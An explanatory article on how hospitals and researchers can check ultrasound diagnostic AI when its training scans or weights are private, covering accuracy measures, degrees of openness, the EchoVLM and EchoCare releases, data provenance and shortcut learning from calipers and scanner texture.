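# Checking AI for ultrasound diagnosis when the training data or the model are not public

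## What ultrasound AI does and why it is hard to check

Ultrasound imaging makes pictures of the inside of the body from the echoes of high-frequency sound. It is cheap, portable and free of ionising radiation, and doctors use it to measure unborn babies, watch the heart beat and examine lumps in the breast or thyroid. Developers have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that use these pictures to estimate whether a lump is cancerous, measure how well a heart pumps or draft the written report. Most of these systems learned from scans that hospitals and companies keep private, and many developers do not release the trained model either. A hospital considering one of these systems has little evidence to judge it by except the accuracy figures that the developer chose to publish. Whether anyone else can confirm those figures depends partly on how the pictures were made, because an ultrasound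 image varies greatly with the machine and the person holding the probe.

### How an ultrasound image comes about

An ultrasound probe contains a row of crystals that turn electricity into sound and sound back into electricity. *Ultrasound fundamentals and their clinical implications for interventional cytopathologists* (Lieu, 2024) explains how the scanner uses them to form an image. A burst of electricity makes the crystals emit a pulse two or three wavelengths long, and for more than 99% of the time the probe only receives. Wherever the pulse crosses a boundary between tissues that resist sound differently, a little of it bounces back. The scanner places each echo from left to right according to which crystal received it, and uses the echo's strength to set the brightness and its delay to calculate the depth. The depth calculation assumes that sound travels at 1,540 metres per second,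 so if an echo arrives after 52 microseconds, the scanner calculates a round trip of 8 cm and shows a dot 4 cm down. This speed is approximate. Sound moves more slowly through silicone, for instance, so the chest muscle behind a silicone breast implant appears deeper than it is.

Higher frequencies show finer detail but fade sooner, so operators scan the breast and thyroid at 10 to 18 megahertz, the abdomen at about 5 and the heart at about 2.5. The losses are severe even near the skin. In Lieu's example, a 10-megahertz echo from bone under 4 cm of tissue returns with a millionth of its original power. The scanner therefore amplifies all echoes (the "gain") and amplifies late ones more than early ones. The operator can adjust both, and also sets how deep the image extends and the focus, the depth at which the beam is narrowest. These settings matter for diagnosis. Lieu shows a malignant breast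 mass whose inner echoes look sharp when the focus is on the mass and blurred when it is too deep. If the depth setting is too shallow, a tumour can lie below the bottom edge of the screen.

The grainy texture of an ultrasound image, called speckle, comes from reflectors in the tissue that are smaller than the wavelength. Their overlapping echoes add up at random into a granular pattern, as *Estimation of Ultrasound Echogenicity Map from B-Mode Images Using Convolutional Neural Network* explains. Low-frequency probes with a curved or fan-shaped field produce larger grains than high-frequency flat ones, according to *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), a study of software that removes speckle.

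Manufacturers then process the picture before it reaches the screen, each in its own way, and published datasets often don't document the processing. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Does Vendor Image Processing Matter?*, measured how this can affect an AI system. They built a small network that imitates the display processing of one General Electric heart scanner, then used images with and without that processing to train other networks to outline the heart's main pumping chamber and its muscular wall. When training and test images matched, the processing made almost no difference. When networks trained on unprocessed images were tested on processed ones, their Dice score (a measure of overlap between two outlines, from 0 to 100) fell by 4.3 points for the chamber and 11.4 for the wall. On a second dataset, the same mismatch lowered the score by less than one point. The effect therefore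 varies a lot, and someone who does not know how the training images were processed cannot predict it.

The operator has even more influence. A CT or MRI scanner covers a set region of the body, and a radiologist can review all of it afterwards. An ultrasound probe images a narrow slice, and the operator decides which slices to look at and which to save. Zhang, Pfob and colleagues (2026) point out in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* that hand pressure alone can change the shape of a breast lump or make the signal from its blood vessels vanish. An incomplete sweep can miss a subtle lesion.

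The archive therefore does not hold everything the operator saw. In *Beyond Report Imitation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a radiologist to compare individual statements from ultrasound reports with the two images saved for each case. The radiologist found no support in the images for 25.2% of the statements that could in principle be scored. The reports may well have been correct, since their writers could draw on the whole live examination. The percentage is rough because it comes from one reader and 301 judgements, but it means that even someone with full access to a hospital's archive does not have the complete examinations.

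### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest systems do one job, and Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, group them by output: a label for the whole image, a box around a structure, or an outline of it. Koios DS, a commercial product, takes images of a breast or thyroid lump and returns a risk category. EchoNet-Dynamic, a research model from Stanford, takes a video of the heart, outlines the left ventricle and calculates the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Such outputs are easy to score because a number or category can be compared directly with the right answer.

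A foundation model is pretrained on a large, mostly unlabelled collection and then adapted to many tasks. SonoBase, which Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) present in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, was unusually pretrained on images with expert outlines, all from public datasets. The user supplies an image and either clicks on the structure of interest or draws a box around it, and the model returns an outline from which measurements are calculated. The error in fetal head circumference was 1.81 mm, less than the usual difference between two human measurers. However, the clicks in the tests were placed at random points inside the true outline, so the scores apply to a user who already knows where the structure is.

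Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LUMI, which writes a report from an instruction and all the images in an examination, 12 on average. Its developers further trained a general-purpose model on 1.46 million hospital examinations. *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) describes models that draft reports from 32 frames per patient. These were trained on a smaller dataset of 8,269 cases from the developers' own institution.

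Free text is much harder to score than a number. A draft can share most of its words with the radiologist's report and still put the lump on the wrong side. Elnaeem (2026) warns in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* that a proofreader can miss an invented measurement because the sentence around it reads well. The gap that Yang and colleagues found makes the problem worse, because a model that learns to imitate full reports also learns to write statements that its images cannot support.

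### What the accuracy figures mean

A model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that are set during training. A toy model that scored a lump as 2 × width + 5 × irregularity would have two weights, 2 and 5. The small network that imitates the General Electric display has 117,000 weights. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without seeing the scans it was trained on.

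Developers usually split their cases. The training set supplies the examples from which the model gets its weights, the validation set helps the developers choose between versions, and the test set stays aside until the end and supplies the published score. One breast study listed in *Artificial intelligence for triple-negative breast cancer from imaging to multi-omics* divided 212 cases into 137 for training, 34 for validation and 41 for testing. With 41 test cases, one more mistake moves the accuracy by over two percentage points. Stenhede and Ranjbar kept each patient inside a single set and scored the test set once, after they had fixed every model. (The word "validation" is a nuisance here. A validation set is tuning material, whereas external validation, described below, is a test on patients from elsewhere.)

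Suppose a test set for a yes-or-no diagnosis contains 100 breast lumps. Biopsy is the reference standard, the source of the answers counted as correct, and it finds cancer in 20 of them.

| | Cancer | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the lump | 18 | 8 |
| System clears the lump | 2 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless lumps that it clears, here 72 of 80, also 90%. A patient who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged lumps that are cancers, here 18 of 26, or 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared lumps that are harmless, here 72 of 74, or 97%.

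Predictive values depend on the case mix, which is the range and difficulty of the patients, including how common the disease is among them. If the same system is used on 1,000 people of whom 20 have cancer, at the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 18 cancers and 98 harmless cases, and the positive predictive value drops from 69% to 16%. A predictive value from a specialist cancer clinic can therefore be wrong for a screening programme even if every number in the paper is right.

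Sensitivity and specificity depend in turn on how high a score must be before the system flags a case. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless lumps score 0.6 and 0.2, the cancer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. In a study of 757 breast masses that Elnaeem cites, a commercial system called S-Detect reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.74 for radiologists working without it. Its higher specificity, 74% against 54% with no loss of sensitivity, probably matters more to a clinic because it affects how many women with harmless lumps go on to have a biopsy.

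### Three ways to check a published result

A rerun means running the original model on the original test data. It needs the weights, the code and the test cases, and it shows whether the developer correctly reported what the model did. It would reveal a mislabelled model file or a scoring bug, but not a flaw in the test itself. Qin and colleagues note that one public benchmark, TG3K, splits its data by frame within 16 videos, so the training set contains near-copies of test images. A specialist model trained only on that dataset scored 98.5 out of 100 for overlap there, ten points above SonoBase, and a rerun would reproduce that score without exposing the flaw.

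An open reproduction uses the published method to train a new model on data that anyone can obtain. If the new model performs well, the method does not depend on the private archive, but this is not evidence about the original weights, which came from different patients. A poor result is harder to interpret because the method may be weaker than its developers believed, there may be too little public data, or the paper may have left out a step. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* lists incomplete reporting of data preparation among the common obstacles to repeating healthcare AI studies.

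External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. This comes closest to what a hospital wants to know, and it can be done without the weights if the developer lets outsiders submit scans and collect the answers. Kumar and Blaivas report that EchoNet-Dynamic's average error in ejection fraction rose from 4.1 percentage points on its own test data to 6.0 on outside data. SonoBase, prompted with a single click, averaged 74.4 for overlap on test images from datasets that had also supplied training images, and 64.5 on seven datasets that its developers had kept entirely out of training. With a box as the prompt, the score did not drop (78.4 and 79.8). The two groups of datasets cover different organs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new places from that of easier or harder anatomy.

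An external test result applies to the sites tested and may not hold at another hospital. A poor result also does not show its cause, which could be the scanners, the patients or a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of disease. With a closed system, testers cannot be sure that a hospital is new to the model unless they know which hospitals supplied the training data.

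Papers do not use these terms consistently. For example, *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* uses "conceptual reproducibility" for any check with the same code and different data, which could be either an open reproduction or an external validation. A claim that somebody has "reproduced" a model means little unless the reader knows which weights and whose patients' data they used.

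### Why the scans stay private

A patient's consent to a scan for their own care does not by itself cover publication of the scan. Rules for children are stricter, and Kumar and Blaivas report that these rules limit the pooling of paediatric scans between hospitals. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict what hospitals may do with identifiable records, so hospitals generally have to remove patients' identities before publishing the records.

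Removing patient identifiers from ultrasound data often means editing the image itself. American professional standards, as Elnaeem describes them, require images to carry patient identifiers, the facility and the date. Scanners commonly write such text into the image, so deleting the name from the file's header does not remove it, and in a video it can appear on every frame. Removing these details protects patients but can make the data harder to check later. Yan and colleagues removed names, identity numbers and contact details from their images and reports, and also removed hospital and department names from the reports. This took out part of the data provenance, the documented history of who was scanned, where and on what machine.

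Labels take expert time. Zhang and colleagues call the annotation of ultrasound video labour-intensive, and some labels take years to confirm. In a Duke University study of 649 thyroid nodules, summarised by Kumar and Blaivas, the reference standard was surgery, needle biopsy or three years of follow-up. A company that has paid for such labels has an obvious reason not to share them with rivals. LUMI's developers, nearly all of them at the company MedAI Technology, avoided the labelling by using reports that doctors had already written. They credit LUMI's performance to the scale and organisation of its data rather than to a new model design. If they are right, its data is the part of LUMI that a competitor would most want. Model weights have commercial value for the same reason, and releasing them also risks patients' privacy, because a model can retain traces of the patients in its training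 data.

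## Finding out what has been released

Developers use the word "open" for very different releases. Some publish only code, some also publish a model that anyone can download and run, and a few include the scans they trained it on. An evaluator therefore starts by listing what outsiders can obtain, because that determines which of the three checks are possible.

### The four parts of a release

In a July 2024 lecture, Vincent Moens named four parts of a trained model that its developer can share or withhold: the code, the training data, the weights and the details of the training procedure. Alsharid, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this list in *On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources*, a survey of public ultrasound datasets and models, and call a model fully open if its developer supplies all four. The details of the training procedure are settings such as the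 number of passes through the data and the size of each correction to the weights. Developers can supply these in either the paper or the training scripts.

Four parts make sixteen combinations, all of which fit into the table below.

| What outsiders can get | Rerun | Open reproduction | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data, weights and procedure | Yes, given the test cases | Yes, on the original data | Yes |
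| Code, weights and procedure | Yes, given the test cases | Yes, on other public data | Yes |
| Code and weights, with or without data | Yes, given the test cases | No | Yes |
| Code, data and procedure | No | Yes, on the original data | No |
| Code and procedure | No | Yes, on other public data | No |
| Weights and procedure, with or without data | After rewriting the code, given the test cases | After rewriting the code | After rewriting the code |
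| Procedure, with or without data | No | After rewriting the code | No |
| Anything less | No | No | No |

A developer can release all four parts and still make a rerun impossible by withholding the test cases, which are not on the list. In the last column, "no" means outsiders cannot do the test without the developer's help.

Which checks are possible also depends partly on which code has been released. The code that runs a finished model is enough for a rerun or an external validation, but an open reproduction needs the training code, or a description good enough to rewrite it from. All three checks need the preprocessing code, which prepares each image by, for example, cropping out the scanner's text and resizing the image. If outsiders prepare the images differently, the model may score badly for that reason alone. Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues (2026) ran into these gaps while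 building *UltraBench 2*, a set of standard tests for ultrasound models. Two earlier test collections had no published preprocessing code, so nobody can recreate their exact images without asking the people who made them. Another team had published code that divides the cases into training and test sets with a fixed random seed (a number that makes a random process repeatable), but the same seed can produce a different division on another machine or software version. A list of the cases in each set avoids this problem, and Qin and colleagues include one in their release of SonoBase.

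Developers of medical language models have begun to use a stricter standard for openness. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reserves "fully open" for models whose weights, training code and training data are all public. It justifies this on security grounds: a small amount of false training data can do disproportionate harm, and a comprehensive audit requires both the data and the steps that turned it into a model.

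A paper's data and code availability statement, usually near the end, is the quickest guide to what has been released. The repository is worth opening too, because a link can lead to an empty page or a different version of the model. Two collections save some searching. *OpenRad* (2026) catalogues 1,694 works on radiology AI with their code and weights, although it leans heavily towards brain MRI. *MHub.ai* (2026) packages published imaging models so that they all run with the same commands, and supplies public reference data with each one so that users can confirm it works properly after installation. This check is useful before a rerun, but it does not test the accuracy figures in the original paper.

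### How much ultrasound AI is open

Alsharid and colleagues searched for public ultrasound datasets from April 2024 to September 2025, using search engines, Google Scholar, social media, ChatGPT and other routes. A second team member checked the details of each dataset. They found 72, of which only five show fetuses and four show the prostate. Doctors often use ultrasound for both, but the team notes that published research in these areas relies mainly on private data. An outsider who wants to check a fetal or prostate system therefore has few public datasets to work with. Some of the 72 are also no use for testing a diagnosis, such as scans of mice and of phantoms, the artificial bodies that engineers use for practice.

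The team gave each dataset a score, SonoDQS, for how fully its owners had described it. Of the 33 details scored, 13, such as the anatomy, the country and the years of scanning, are worth two points each, and the other 20 are worth one. The score is the dataset's share of the 46 possible points. The team then sorted the datasets by score into seven tiers, from diamond down to unrated. About 40% of the datasets are bronze, the fifth tier, and the only diamond one is a collection of 550 liver images.

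Alsharid and colleagues make clear that SonoDQS does not measure whether the images are sharp or the labels correct. It is also only a rough guide to data provenance. The 13 main details count twice, but others count only once, including the make of the scanner, the way experts labelled the images and the patients' age and sex. A dataset whose owners supply all the main details and none of the others would score 26 out of 46, or 0.565. That score falls between tiers, because the published boundaries end bronze at 0.50 and start silver at 0.57, presumably because of a misprint. Anyone using the ratings to choose test data would do better to read the individual entries.

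To find models, the team searched 379 ultrasound papers published since 2022 in two leading journals and at one large conference, and then popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 52 models that met their definition of open, and a later Google Scholar search raised the total to 56. Even if all 52 had come from the 379 papers, that would be about one paper in seven. The share of models that are open could be higher, because some ultrasound papers present no model. But open models are probably more common in the prominent journals and popular code the team searched than elsewhere.

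The team's table lists 56 models, all with code, but one of them, AAU-net, appears twice. Of the 55 different models, 21 have public code, data and weights, 30 lack the weights, and four lack public training data.

Alsharid and colleagues count a model as open even without its weights if the code, the training data and the training details are public, because in theory anyone could then train the model in the same way and obtain the weights. In practice, training usually begins from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so a second run produces a similar model with different weights. Radhachandran and colleagues ask for five runs of every task, with different seeds, because scores vary between runs. Outsiders can therefore retrain the 30 models but cannot rerun the originals. If the new model scores five points lower than the published one, they cannot tell whether the original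 figure was wrong or their own copy is worse. The rule is reasonable for researchers who want to build on a method, but too generous for a hospital, which will use one particular set of weights on its patients.

The team's score for models, SonoMQS, has a similar weakness. It is based on twelve yes-or-no questions. Public training data, public weights, shared code and stated training details are worth two points each. The other eight questions are worth one point each and are mostly about paperwork, such as whether the paper mentions its funding, ethics approval and competing interests. The total is divided by 16, so a developer who withheld all of the first four items but met the other eight criteria would score 0.50, the same as PAD-detection, a model with public code and data. FUNSR, which has no public weights, scores 0.88, higher than the foundation model USFM, which scores 0.81 with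 code, data and weights all listed as public. Alsharid and colleagues present SonoMQS as a measure of reporting and say that it is no guide to accuracy. It is also a poor guide to whether a model can be checked, and the separate columns for data, weights and code are more useful.

Entries like these also go out of date. The survey lists SAMUS, a model that outlines structures, as having no public weights, but Radhachandran and colleagues included it among the pretrained models they tested in 2026. Either its developers released the weights after the survey or the entry was already wrong.

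The survey set out to find open work, so it cannot show how common closed work is. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a better idea in their review of thyroid AI, *Application progress of artificial intelligence in managing thyroid disease*. They screened 1,837 records and kept 30 clinical studies that had tested a model on at least 50 patients. In 27 of the 30 studies (90%), the data were proprietary and access was restricted. The number of studies that did not disclose their preprocessing code was also 27, so both were true of at least 24 studies. The sample is small and includes work on microscope slides and other scans as well as ultrasound, so 90% is not a precise figure for ultrasound. But if sharing were normal in the field, the sample would have to be very unusual to produce these results.

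Lu and colleagues illustrate the cost with ThyNet, a system for thyroid nodules. Its developers reported an accuracy of 89.1%, and a separate group that tried to replicate the result got 64%. The review calls this a reproducibility crisis, but it does not explain whether the second group used the original weights or the original patients. The drop could mean that the first figure was wrong, that a rebuilt model was worse or that the new patients were harder to diagnose. (The review's own table gives 89.1% as ThyNet's specificity, which is a further reason to go back to the original paper before quoting the figure.)

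### What "available on request" means

Many datasets are neither public nor completely closed. *EchoDino* (2026) is a foundation model for heart scans of children and adults. Its developers trained it partly on scans from Texas Children's Hospital, which are not public. In a typical data statement, they write that anonymised data "may be made available" on reasonable request, subject to institutional review, approval and any data-use agreement. A person who wants to check the model must write to the researchers, persuade them that the request is reasonable, wait for the hospital's decision and probably sign a contract. Any of these steps can end in a refusal, and nobody has promised to share the data. "Available with permission" usually means the same thing, but makes it clearer that the data's owner decides, so researchers who are happy to share may still be unable to.

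Some requests only require users to sign a standard agreement before downloading a public dataset. Alsharid and colleagues also class these datasets as "available on request", a label they give to 13 of the 72 datasets in their table. Those 13 include three of the four largest entries, among them MIMIC-IV-ECHO, a heart collection listed at 525,000 items. The extra step does not lower a dataset's SonoDQS rating because, for access, SonoDQS scores only whether the owners have stated the route. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has a gold rating.

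A signed agreement can still hinder a check, because the person who signs it often cannot share the data. Radhachandran and colleagues host copies of most of the datasets in UltraBench 2 so that every tester works from identical files. For two of the twelve, one of kidneys and one of gallbladders, each tester has to sign a research agreement, get the raw files from the owner and prepare them with the benchmark's software. Such agreements may also exclude companies, or hospitals that are choosing a product rather than doing research.

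Alsharid and colleagues recorded the route to each dataset but did not report how many applications the owners grant or how long applications take. It is therefore safest, when planning a check, to treat data "on request" as unavailable until someone has applied and received the files.

### EchoVLM: open weights, private scans

EchoVLM is a vision-language model that drafts reports, suggests diagnoses and answers questions about scans of seven body systems. In *EchoVLM*, She, Lu and colleagues (2025) call it the first "open-source" ultrasound model of its size, and they kept the phrase in the 2026 conference version. In both versions they offer the source code and the weights, but not the 1.47 million training images, which came from 208,941 cases at 15 hospitals in China.

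She and Lu (2025) posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Two days later they put code they describe as "full, uncleaned" on GitHub. On the model's Hugging Face page, they list full training code, a benchmark test set and a second version of the model as "coming soon".

Without that test set, outsiders cannot reproduce the main results, which rest on 3,000 private reports and 27,577 images. They can rerun a smaller test that She and colleagues did on a public collection of breast, thyroid and liver reports kept out of EchoVLM's training. Anyone can download both the collection and the model. The tester has to use the older weights, because in December 2025 the developers released a newer model under the same name, built on a different general-purpose model, and its scores cannot be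 used to check the paper's results. The older weights went online ten months before the conference version of the paper appeared, so it would be sensible to ask the developers whether the final figures came from those weights.

An open reproduction would have to use other scans and could repeat only part of the training procedure. The paper gives the main settings, including one pass through the data on eight graphics processors. But much of the training text came from other AI models, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4V, which turned the hospital reports into questions and answers. She et al. publish the prompts they used and describe how automatic filters and expert checks cut 3.42 million raw items to 1.8 million. The same prompts would still produce different text, even with the same models, and commercial models of that age are eventually withdrawn.

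The release is most useful for external validation. Any hospital with suitable computers can run the weights on its own patients' scans without sending them to the developers. She and colleagues also name all 15 hospitals that supplied training data, so a tester can choose a hospital that is not on the list.

### EchoCare: how open is "fully open"?

EchoCare is a foundation model for tasks such as outlining a tumour or classifying a liver lesion. In *A Fully Open and Generalizable Foundation Model for Ultrasound Clinical Applications*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 4.5 million images from 138 datasets. They offer the weights and source code on GitHub, and the images on a separate project page.

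Other groups have used EchoCare's weights, which is good evidence that they are usable. Radhachandran and colleagues tested EchoCare alongside its competitors in UltraBench 2, and *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes EchoCare-CLIP, which builds on EchoCare to connect ultrasound images with text.

It is less clear whether the images have been released. Zhang, Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that they "will release" the collection upon publication, and in their conclusion that they have already made it public. In their availability statement, they offer both the curated images and a list of download links to the original datasets. A copy of the curated images would give every user the files that EchoCare was trained on. With only the links, each user would have to collect 138 datasets, some of which may have moved or changed, and repeat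 the cleaning.

It is also unclear how the developers could share everything. They found most of the datasets on public sites, but to cover neglected parts of the body they also filed formal access requests, for example for EchoNet-Dynamic's heart videos, and asked researchers who had published ultrasound studies for images. The availability statement does not separate those images from the rest or mention whether their owners agreed to redistribution. Anyone relying on the description "fully open" can check this by downloading the collection and counting the datasets. If the images obtained by request are missing, an open reproduction is still possible, but on a smaller collection with less of the anatomy that the developers had made a special effort to include.

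The description of the training has a flaw too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues list the number of training steps (one million), the batch size and the learning rate, but they give epsilon as 0.9. Epsilon is a tiny number, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero during training. At 0.9 it would greatly shrink many of the corrections to the weights. This is probably a typing error, and the training code would show which value was used, if the "source code" on GitHub includes it.

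The released weights may not be enough to reproduce EchoCare's published scores, because the developers trained the model further on each task, such as grading breast lumps, before testing it. Their availability statement mentions the pretrained model and the evaluation scripts but not the versions trained for each task. Unless the repository also contains those versions, outsiders have to repeat the further training themselves, and a small difference from the published score could come from that step.

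## Tracing the training data back to the scanner

Any developer can publish useful facts about the training data without releasing any scans. EchoVLM, for example, names its 15 hospitals. Following one image, say of a breast lump, from the patient to the training set helps show which facts matter. If one of these facts is missing, no later argument for the system's safety can rely on it.

### From the patient to the training set

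The record starts with who the patient was and why she had a scan. Without the reason, a hospital cannot tell whether the case mix resembles its own. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) documents this step clearly. The data came from a registry of 123,000 people who had breast imaging in Hawaii and the Pacific Islands between 2009 and 2023. For each woman with invasive cancer, the researchers picked three without it, matched by birth year and scanner make. A reader can therefore tell that the cancer rate of one in four results from this sampling and is not the rate in an ordinary clinic.

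A tester also needs to know the operator's experience, the scanner's make, model and software version, the probe's frequency and the settings used. Without these details, a tester who sees a model fail at a new hospital cannot tell whether the equipment caused the failure. They vary a lot between studies. *Diagnostic performance of ultrasound characteristics-based artificial intelligence models for thyroid nodules*, a review that pools earlier results, mentions one study with probes of 3 to 9 and 5 to 12 megahertz and another with a probe of 12 to 15 megahertz. The software version is easy to overlook. In *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024), every scan came from identical hardware, but software updates during the project changed the look of the calipers, the small crosses an operator places on the image to take measurements.

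The operator then chooses which frames to save. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a study of liver cancer screening, describes a common routine in which radiologists stored the same standard views for every patient and added pictures of any lesion they found. A model trained on such an archive could learn that any non-standard view means disease. The record should therefore include the rule for saving frames and the number of frames per patient. It should also include a coded patient number, so that later checks can find patients who appear in both the training and the test data.

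After that, someone edits the files. The liver team used one model to cut away everything outside the fan-shaped picture, including the patient's details, and another to paint over the calipers. For *Deep learning prediction of renal anomalies for prenatal ultrasound diagnosis*, a study of fetal kidneys, researchers removed coloured marks and patient details, then checked every image. Such edits belong in the record because they can introduce new patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with photographs of skin lesions. Most lesions in the training photographs were in the middle, and the network filled the space beyond the edges with zeros, so it learned to treat anything near an edge as healthy skin and outlined lesions there poorly. Cropping every ultrasound image to centre the lump could cause the same fault.

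The last two entries are the label, with its source and date, and a list of what the developers left out. A radiologist on the liver study removed poor-quality images. That is reasonable, but the published accuracy therefore applies only to images a radiologist had already accepted. If a paper doesn't mention that images were removed, readers will assume its accuracy figure covers blurred images too.

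Public datasets often lack much of this information. *XBusNet*, a study of software that outlines breast lumps, found no widely available breast ultrasound dataset that combines outlines, detailed descriptions of the lumps and biopsy results. It urges future dataset owners to publish the scanning details too.

### How a measurement mark becomes a shortcut

Suppose the operators at one hospital place measurement calipers on the images of 90 of every 100 cancers but only 30 of every 100 harmless lumps. In a training set with equal numbers of both, three out of four images with calipers show cancer. A model that labels every image with calipers as cancer and every other image as harmless is right 80% of the time, without using the tissue at all. Calipers are also bright and sharp and have a standard shape, which makes them much easier to learn than the ragged edge of a tumour. Training adjusts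 the weights to reduce the error, so nothing steers the model towards the tumour if the calipers reduce the error enough. On-screen text has the same effect, and body markers, the small drawings that show where the operator held the probe, can have it too.

Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, using scans from a national pregnancy screening programme. They trained a model on 2,830 images, all with text or calipers on them, to tell whether an image showed the baby's head, abdomen, thigh bone or something else. Across ten training runs, the model was right on average for 97.0% of 423 marked test images but only 85.6% of 391 unmarked ones.

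Some of that gap could come from image quality, because operators mark the images they intend to use, which are usually the best ones. A doctor who scored the images gave the marked head scans an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the unmarked ones 2.9. To separate the two causes, Mikolaj and colleagues tried six ways of erasing the marks before training. The best method raised accuracy on unmarked images to 93.8%, with no significant change on marked images. The marks therefore account for roughly eight of the eleven points, and poorer images may account for the rest.

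Erasing the marks did not help with patients from another country. On 9,056 unmarked foreign images, accuracy was 80.5% without erasure and between 79.2% and 80.8% with it. Accuracy was higher, at 84.7%, when the training set included some unmarked images, although results varied by three or four points from run to run. The foreign collection also contained scans from earlier in pregnancy, so the calipers were only one of several differences from the training data.

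*Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2020) removes the doubt about image quality. Clinicians added the usual marks to copies of 668 unmarked images, so the two test sets differed only in the marks. A model trained on 1,791 marked images to draw a box around each nodule found 98% of the nodules in the marked copies and 41% in the unmarked originals. Average precision, a score that also penalises boxes in the wrong place, fell from 98.0 to 24.1 out of 100. The results on unmarked images are the relevant ones for a clinic that wants the software to find nodules before anyone has measured them. Using software to erase the marks from the training images raised average precision on the unmarked originals to 84.3.

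Putting marks on every training image, so that they no longer predict the label, may not stop a model from relying on them. Yao and colleagues tried a version of this with small image crops, some with a nodule and some without. They drew false marks on the nodule-free training crops and left the real marks on the nodule crops. The model classified 98.4% of test crops correctly when they were marked in the same way, but only 64.5% when none had marks. It may have learned to tell false marks from real ones. A training technique that limits how much detail reaches the final decision raised accuracy on unmarked crops to 95.9%.

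Marks do no harm if operators place them equally often on images of both classes. In *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, a study of ovarian tumours, about 80% of both the benign and the malignant images had calipers. The model's sensitivity was 88.8% on images with calipers and 89.6% on those without, and its specificity was 79.1% and 82.4%. It is therefore useful to record how often marks appear in each class, not just overall. *BUSClean* (2024), which describes software for cleaning breast scans, found calipers on 16.3% of the 780 images in BUSI, a popular public dataset, and text on 16.9%. *BUSClean* notes that many papers that use BUSI to develop AI do not mention filtering out the calipers.

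Anyone who can submit images to a system can test it for this kind of shortcut, without the weights or the training data. The tester takes unmarked images, has an operator add marks in the usual way, submits both versions and compares the answers case by case. A video of a routine examination can also supply both versions. Lin and colleagues used 110 recordings in which the operator froze the picture and then added text and calipers. The anatomy did not change after the freeze, so the model's outline should not have changed. Yet the average overlap between the outlines before and after marking was only 82 out of 100 for the cervix and 89 for the fetal head. For a model trained on images without marks, the figures were 97 and 98.

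Erasing marks from old images is easier but less conclusive, because the erasing software can leave smudges that the model may react to. Comparing marked images with unmarked images of other patients is weaker still. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* shows why, using skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The model did better on photographs with patches, but those lesions may have been easier to diagnose. The researchers therefore also inserted patches beside malignant lesions. Testing malignant lesions is more important, because a mark that the model associates with harmless cases could make it miss a cancer.

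### When the scanner predicts the disease

A scanner's processing gives its images a recognisable texture, which remains after all the text is erased. In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a Danish team trained networks that correctly identified the scanner from pregnancy scans about 97% of the time. If a cancer clinic favours one make and a screening clinic another, a model that recognises the make can guess the diagnosis without using any information about the lump.

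A model's internal features may contain information about the scanner that doesn't affect its answers. To check whether it does, the Danish team examined the network's last layer, which gives each feature a weight for each possible answer. They trained a separate last layer to identify the scanner from the same features, then measured the angle between the two sets of weights. If both sets point in a similar direction, the features that decide the answer also identify the scanner. In a model that recognises standard views of the fetus, the two sets were almost unrelated. The team then selected images so that about 70% of each view came from a single scanner. The two sets of weights became more similar, most clearly in a model trained to identify both the view and the scanner, but accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The team also checked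 SA-SonoNet, which predicts premature birth, and found only a weak link to the scanner.

This method requires the weights, but *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a symptom of shortcuts that outsiders can look for if the system gives a risk score. In the study, a model for detecting collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain, overestimated the risk for patients with a drain and underestimated it for those without. For ultrasound, a tester could compare the predicted risk with the actual rate of disease for each make of scanner. That only works if the scanner's name is still attached to each image, which is a reason to keep it when deleting the patient's name.

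### Where the right answer comes from

A label is only as reliable as its reference standard. Biopsy is usually the most reliable, but doctors do biopsies mainly on lumps that worry them. A dataset limited to biopsied lumps therefore leaves out the obviously harmless ones that a clinic sees every day. Using follow-up as well brings those lumps in, but it takes a year or more, and a slow-growing cancer can look stable for that long.

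Either result must also be matched to the right lump. Under American practice standards, as Zhang and colleagues summarise them, operators should record a breast lump's location and its distance from the nipple, which makes the matching easier. The Hawaii researchers took their cancer diagnoses from a tumour registry and matched them to images by side of the body where they could. They also accepted images with no recorded side, so some may show the healthy breast of a woman with cancer.

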